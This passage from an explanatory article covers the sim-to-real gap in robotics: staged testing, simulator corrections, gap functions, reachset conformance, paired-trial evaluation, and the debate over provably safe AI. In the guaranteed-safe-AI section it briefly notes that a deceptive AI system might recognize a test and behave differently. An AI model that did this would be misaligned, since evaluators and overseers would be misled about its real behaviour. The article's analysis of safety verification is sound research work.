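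The limit also has to be measured relative to the last policy the engineer tested. If each of five rounds lets the policy visit some state 1.5 times as often as in the round before, and nobody collects new data, the final policy may visit that state 7.6 times as often as the tested policy did.

### Raising the severity of tests in stages

The data that a correction needs most often come from the hardest landings and fastest turns, which are also the most likely to break the machine. Engineers can approach these conditions gradually. For a jumping robot, the stages might be:

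1. Hang the robot with its feet off the floor and play the motion. This reveals motor delay and weak torque without any impacts.
2. Try the lowest useful jump under a slack safety rope.
3. Raise the height a little at a time. At each height, compare landing speed, joint torque and foot slip with the simulator's predictions, and continue only if they agree within a margin set in advance.
4. Remove the rope after the robot has landed reliably at full height.

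The puck on the partly polished floor shows why small stages help. The test launches went up to 1.5 m/s, and the optimizer's launch was at 2.43 m/s. At an intermediate speed of 1.8 m/s, the puck would have slid 0.65 m instead of the predicted 0.55 m, revealing the error while the puck was still well short of the limit. Small stages give no such warning if a failure has a sharp threshold, as when a hot motor suddenly shuts down.

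Ropes and smaller machines reduce the damage from a fall but change the physics. If a taut rope carries 20% of a robot's weight, the maximum friction force under its feet drops by 20%. The robot may slip when it otherwise would not, and the rope can keep it upright after a mistake that would have made it fall. A slack rope avoids both effects until the robot falls.

A half-size robot with the same proportions and materials has an eighth of the weight and hits the ground with a sixteenth of the energy. To move in the same way as the full-size robot, it has to complete each motion in 71% of the time, so a 20 ms delay in its electronics has the same effect as a 28 ms delay at full size. Half-size tests therefore exaggerate problems with delay. They also conceal problems with flexibility, because the robot's links bend only half as much relative to their length.

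### When the optimizer exploits the correction

A learned correction can still be wrong where the data are thin, and a new search can find those errors too.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer with Neural-Augmented Robot Simulation*, Golemo, Taïga and colleagues recorded about half an hour of random movements by a small robot arm, then used the recordings to train one network to correct a simulator and another to replace it. The replacement predicted the recorded motions very well, but policies trained in it did no better on the real arm than policies trained in the unmodified simulator. Policies trained in the corrected simulator did significantly better. The simulator's equations probably helped by keeping predictions reasonable in states that weren't in the recordings.

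In a simulated task where an arm had to strike a ball towards a goal, the policy trained with the correction aimed correctly but hit too softly. The random movements used to train the network had rarely touched the ball, so it had learned little about hitting it. Golemo and colleagues suggest recording an expert's movements as well.

Another safeguard is to penalize large corrections, as ASAP does. Its errors were lower with a moderate penalty than with a weak one, but a very strong penalty prevented the network from matching the recordings. The most direct protection is to check the corrected simulator like any other. The engineer runs the newly selected policy on the machine, calculates the ratio of actual to predicted improvement, and rejects the policy if the ratio is poor. *MF-SCBO* (2026) similarly adds a check to a trust-region method that mixes low- and high-fidelity evaluations.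 If a promising design's predicted score looks unreliable, the method evaluates that design at the highest fidelity before building the next search around it.

### Rare failures in a small number of trials

These procedures are practical only with few real trials, too few to reliably reveal uncommon failures. If a policy causes a fall in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing no falls is 60% in 10 trials and 28% in 25. It takes 59 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

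Engineers can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the robot came to failing. Ten landings without a fall are weak evidence about a 5% risk, but if the motors reached 95% of their torque limit in three of them, the policy has little margin. Engineers can also create difficult conditions on purpose. If most falls follow a landing with the body tilted by more than 5 degrees, ten trials that start with that tilt are more informative than ten ordinary ones. The tilted trials measure the risk for tilted landings only, so engineers still have to estimate how often such landings occur in normal use.

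Choosing between policies based on a few real trials also brings back selection bias. If five policies each succeed 80% of the time and each gets 10 trials, the highest of the five scores will average 9.3 out of 10.

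## What can be guaranteed when the simulator is known to be wrong

A few real trials cannot rule out rare failures, so engineers sometimes look for a proof instead. They can often prove that a policy keeps a model of the machine within a safe region. To extend the proof to the real machine, they must also assume a limit on how far its behavior can differ from the model's.

Suppose an engineer knows only that the coefficient of friction between the sliding puck and the floor is between 0.2 and 0.3. As in worst-case training, the lowest friction sets the limit, so the fastest launch guaranteed to stop within 1 m is 1.98 m/s. A simulator that assumes 0.3 would allow 2.43 m/s. If the true coefficient is 0.3, the puck launched at 1.98 m/s stops after 0.67 m, and the engineer has given up 18% of the possible launch speed for the guarantee.

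The lower limit of 0.2 on the friction coefficient has to come from measurements of the floor, because the equations of motion don't imply it. Those measurements may have missed a slippery patch. If the coefficient there is 0.1, the proof is still mathematically valid, but its premise is false and the "safe" launch slides 2 m.

A correct friction range is not enough either if the model leaves something out. Suppose the floor slopes down by one degree in the direction of travel. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, an object launched at 1.98 m/s slides 1.10 m. The friction is within the assumed range, but the model has no term for the slope. A more general guarantee has to bound the difference between the model and reality, whatever its cause.

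### Bounding the gap at every state

A simulation-gap function is a bound of this kind. Let f(x, u) be the next state that a model predicts from state x and action u, and let f̂(x, u) be the true next state of the system it describes. For each component of the state, such as a position or a speed, the gap function γ satisfies

|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

The engineer then designs a controller that works for every next state between f − γ and f + γ. If the controller avoids obstacles across this whole range, it also avoids them on the true system, because the true next state always lies in it.

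Engineers can measure the gap only at a finite grid of sample states, so they assume a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast it can change between them. Suppose the gap is at most 2 mm at every sample, every state is within 10 mm of a sample, and the gap changes by at most 0.1 mm per millimetre. The gap is then at most 3 mm everywhere.

Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a neural network whose output is at least as large as the measured gap at every sample. Between samples, both the true gap and the network's output can change, so they add a margin for each:

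γ(x, u) = network(x, u) + L_net√(ε_x² + ε_u²) + L_x ε_x + L_u ε_u

Here ε_x and ε_u are the largest distances from any state or action to the nearest sample. L_net limits how fast the network's output changes, and L_x and L_u limit how fast the true gap changes with the state and the action.

In one case study, a wheeled robot that could move in any direction had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller designed with a simple mathematical model hit an obstacle in the more detailed simulator Gazebo, but a second controller, designed with the gap function, reached the target safely. In the other, a controller had to keep a pendulum's angle between 0 and 0.2 radians. It failed in the simulator PyBullet when designed without the gap function and succeeded when designed with it.

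The safety margin can be large. For the wheeled robot, the paper's figures imply a margin of about 0.2 m per step, on top of a fitted gap of up to 0.11 m. The robot can move at most 0.3 m along each axis in one step, so the guaranteed error bound is nearly as large as the movement. Spacing the samples more closely would shrink the margin but lengthen data collection, and this case study took about a day and a half of data collection and optimization.

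Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate L_x and L_u from data, which can miss an abrupt change. If samples are taken every 2 cm along the puck's floor, a strip of oil 1 cm wide can lie between two of them. Friction jumps at the edge of the strip, so no finite Lipschitz constant is correct there. If the model is accurate on the rest of the floor, the gap is zero at every sample, and the estimated bound is zero even on the oil.

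The method also needs data from the system it makes guarantees about. Sangeerth and Jagtap took theirs from Gazebo and PyBullet, assuming that these simulators closely resemble reality. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024), which introduced the approach, made the same assumption and offered "100% correctness guarantees". In both papers, the bound applies to the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator. If the detailed simulator has the wrong friction coefficient or leaves out motor delay, the controller can satisfy the theorem and still fail on a robot.

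### A gap function for noisy simulators

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) extend the method to simulators with random noise, in which the same state and action can lead to different next states. They bound the difference between the model's prediction and the average next state. For TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, they estimated this average by repeating each sample 1,000 times.

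The simulated TurtleBot hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs with a controller from the earlier method, which ignores noise, and in none of 1,000 runs with the new controller. All runs began from the same position. The data again came from Gazebo, and from PyBullet for a second test with a pendulum. The paper leaves real-world measurements to future work.

Sangeerth and colleagues give a guarantee of 95.95% for the TurtleBot. This is the probability that the repeated samples estimated the average closely enough for the bound to hold, not the share of runs that will succeed. Their proof derives this probability for one state and action at a time, but a whole run needs the bound to hold at every state along the way.

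The guarantee also covers only the average path. If that path clears an obstacle by 10 cm and individual runs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5 cm, about 2% of runs hit the obstacle. The test had no collisions, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not imply this result.

Some of the paper's printed numbers are inconsistent. The chance that an average over N runs is wrong by more than δ is at most M/(δ²N), where M is an upper limit on the variance. For the robot's position, the paper gives M = 0.007, δ = 0.01 and N = 1,000, so the chance is at most 7%, but the paper prints 0.28%. Recalculating the whole guarantee from the printed variances gives about 57% instead of 95.95%.

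The size of the gap is also a problem. The bound on position is about 0.11 m per step, but the robot can drive only 0.01 m in each 0.01 s step. An error that large could push the robot backwards faster than it can drive forwards, so no controller could be guaranteed to reach the target. The runs in Gazebo are therefore better evidence for this controller than the stated percentage is.

An engineer could apply the same method to a real robot, but collecting the data would be much harder. The robot would have to visit tens of thousands of positions to sample within 1 cm of every point in a 3 m square. At each position, it would have to try many actions, and repeat each one if its motion is noisy. Every additional state variable multiplies the number of samples needed.

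### Enlarging the model until it contains the data

Reachset conformance needs only recordings of the real system's outputs, not a grid of samples over every state. A system's reachable set contains every output it could produce at a given time, from a given start and planned inputs. A model is reachset-conformant if its reachable set always contains the real system's. An engineer then verifies safety by checking that the model's reachable sets do not overlap any unsafe region (*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026).

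Lützow and Althoff (2024) note in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* that conformance is necessary and sufficient for transferring such safety results to the real system. They also acknowledge that a finite number of measurements can show only that the model conforms to those measurements, not that it conforms in general.

Suppose ten test launches of the puck give friction coefficients between 0.24 and 0.29. The smallest range that contains all ten allows a launch at 2.17 m/s. If the puck crosses a part of the floor with a coefficient of 0.2 on the next launch, it slides 1.2 m. The model was conformant for all ten test launches but not for the new one.

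Suppose the engineer centres the range on 0.265 and widens it equally in both directions until it contains the first ten launches. The eleventh falls outside only if it lies further from 0.265 than all of them. If the launches are independent and conditions stay the same, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the furthest, so the chance of such a surprise is 1 in 11.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, generalize this result to models with several adjustable uncertainties. Their method, ConfID, works in three steps:

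1. Start with a fixed model and choose which quantities may be uncertain, such as the initial state, the motor torque or the sensor noise.
2. Record the real system many times.
3. Use a linear program to find the sizes of these uncertainties that keep the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every recording.

With d adjustable sizes and n recordings, the model contains a new recording with an average probability of at least

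1 − d/(n + 1)

Lützow and colleagues tested ConfID on a simulated pendulum that was 5% longer than the one in the model. ConfID kept the wrong length and added uncertainty to cover the difference. With five adjustable sizes and 500 recordings, theory guarantees that the model contains at least 95% of new recordings. The chance that an unlucky set of recordings makes this false is below one in a million. Raising the coverage to 98% with the same confidence takes about 1,160 recordings.

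They also fitted the model to 200 half-second windows of motion recorded from a KUKA industrial robot arm, and it reproduced about 98% of new windows. Recordings from a real arm are stronger evidence about reality than data from Gazebo, but the new windows came from the same collection of trajectories, so the result does not show how well the model would cover a different kind of movement.

The guarantee holds only if new recordings come from the same distribution as the old ones, and Lützow and colleagues state that it fails when operating conditions change. Optimizing a new policy can change those conditions, so 95% coverage for gentle landings does not guarantee any level of coverage for the hard landings that the new policy might produce.

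Reachset conformance also checks each moment separately. Suppose a pendulum's measured angle is either +a or −a and stays the same from one step to the next. The reachable set at each step contains both values, so the sets also allow a jump from +a to −a. This does not matter if the engineer only wants to show that the angle never exceeds a. A claim about the order of events needs a stricter condition called trace conformance, which requires the model to reproduce each recording as a whole.

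ConfID requires smooth equations, so it has difficulty with contact, where a rigid impact changes velocity instantly. On the KUKA arm, even a smoothed friction law changed so steeply near zero speed that the calculated error limits sometimes grew without bound over several steps.

### Correcting simulated scores with paired trials

Often an engineer only needs to know how well a policy performs on average. In that case, statistical methods can correct the simulator's scores without bounding its error in every state.

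Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their version of this approach SureSim. They simulate a policy in many randomly chosen scenes and run it on the real robot in a few of them. If Y is the real score in a scene and S the simulated score, the estimate is

average of S over all scenes + average of (Y − S) over the paired scenes

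Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 60 of those scenes, the real robot also attempts the task and succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 78% in simulation. The simulator overestimates success by 18 percentage points in these paired scenes, so the corrected estimate is 62%.

The estimate is right on average however inaccurate the simulator is, because the paired trials measure its bias. A better simulator makes the estimate more precise. Even with unlimited simulation, the method helps only if the difference Y − S varies less than the real score Y, which requires

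correlation between Y and S > σ_S/(2σ_Y)

where σ_S and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the two scores. If these are equal, the correlation has to exceed 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and other small objects. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled other objects. They tried 60 real objects from five positions each and simulated up to 700 additional objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. SureSim's 90% confidence interval for the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. They estimate that the method reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25%.

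SureSim's saving was over 20% for π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, when the correlation was 0.59. Without a difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and SureSim no longer helped. More simulations could not make up for the lack of correlation.

The confidence interval is valid only if the real and simulated scenes come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so most of their additional simulated objects came from a separate library. They removed kinds of objects that had no real counterpart, but the two collections may still have differed in ways that affected the scores.

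SureSim can correct for a consistent exploit. Suppose a policy succeeds in every simulation but in only 60% of real trials. The average correction is then −40 percentage points, which gives the right estimate of 60%. Because every simulated score is the same, running more simulations does not narrow the confidence interval, and all the information about the policy's real success rate comes from the real trials.

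Unlike a safety proof, the method does not guarantee anything about individual runs. A policy with an average success rate of 95% may damage the robot in the other 5% of runs. The result also applies only to a policy chosen before the paired trials, so a re-optimized policy needs new trials.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending conditional safety proofs from robots to AI systems in general, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then either proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

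They argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for powerful AI. Testers can miss a serious fault, conditions can change after deployment, and a deceptive system might recognize a test and behave differently. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better engineering theory later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

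Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety they could provide. A trained simulator whose workings nobody understands ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models formally proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. A sound simplification allows everything that the detailed laws allow. This requirement resembles reachset conformance, except that the model must contain what physical theory permits instead of what engineers have measured.

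Even perfect knowledge of physical law would leave out facts about the particular situation. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a molecule's toxicity, which depends on the state of human cells as well as on physics.

### The dispute over physical models

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They first reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. For example, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

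(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001 and a robot makes 50 decisions per second, the guarantee is 61% for a ten-second run and 5% for a one-minute run. Long runs therefore need a very small ε, and the engineer has to justify that value for the states the policy visits.

Their second reply is that an AI system has to predict the world well to carry out complicated and dangerous plans, so if AI can become that capable, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a model could be accurate enough for planning and still not be accurate enough for a safety proof. A planner needs only one plan that works and can correct mistakes along the way, while a proof has to cover everything that might happen.

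They also point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. For example, someone can inspect and test the figure of 0.2 in the puck's friction range, although an explicit assumption can still be false.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Its main example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the program would run as designed, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. According to one analysis cited in the essay, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software verification would leave about 80% of the risk.

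The essay also questions whether anyone could model the most serious threats in enough detail. It argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, an advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a simulation would also need data on their initial state. The essay concludes that strong guarantees about physical behaviour are unlikely in the near term, and that we can expect at most guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

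*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, makes a similar objection to proofs about DNA, noting that biologists do not yet know what much of human RNA does. The speaker supports using AI to write formally verified software but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

In a response published with the essay, a reader argues that the essay attacks a straw man. Supporters of formal verification could prove a narrower claim, such as that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain known pathogens, without predicting every effect of a DNA sequence on the human body. Such a proof would depend mainly on the machine and its list of forbidden sequences. It would not show that every sequence missing from the list is harmless.

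Engineers can also design a machine so that its safety is easier to prove. If the puck must never travel more than 1 m, they can put a wall at the 1 m mark. The safety claim then depends on whether the wall can stop a puck at the launcher's top speed, rather than on the floor's friction or slope. Engineers can test the wall directly and build it several times stronger than necessary. This works because the specification is simple and a physical barrier can enforce it. Such a barrier is much harder to find for a humanoid that must not fall, or for an AI system whose harmful effects depend on how people use its answers.

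AI systems have become much better at producing computer-checked proofs since 2024, as Dalrymple and colleagues hoped. This makes it easier to show that a policy is safe in a given model. To show that the model includes everything the real system might do, engineers still need measurements, or a design that makes the unmeasured details irrelevant.
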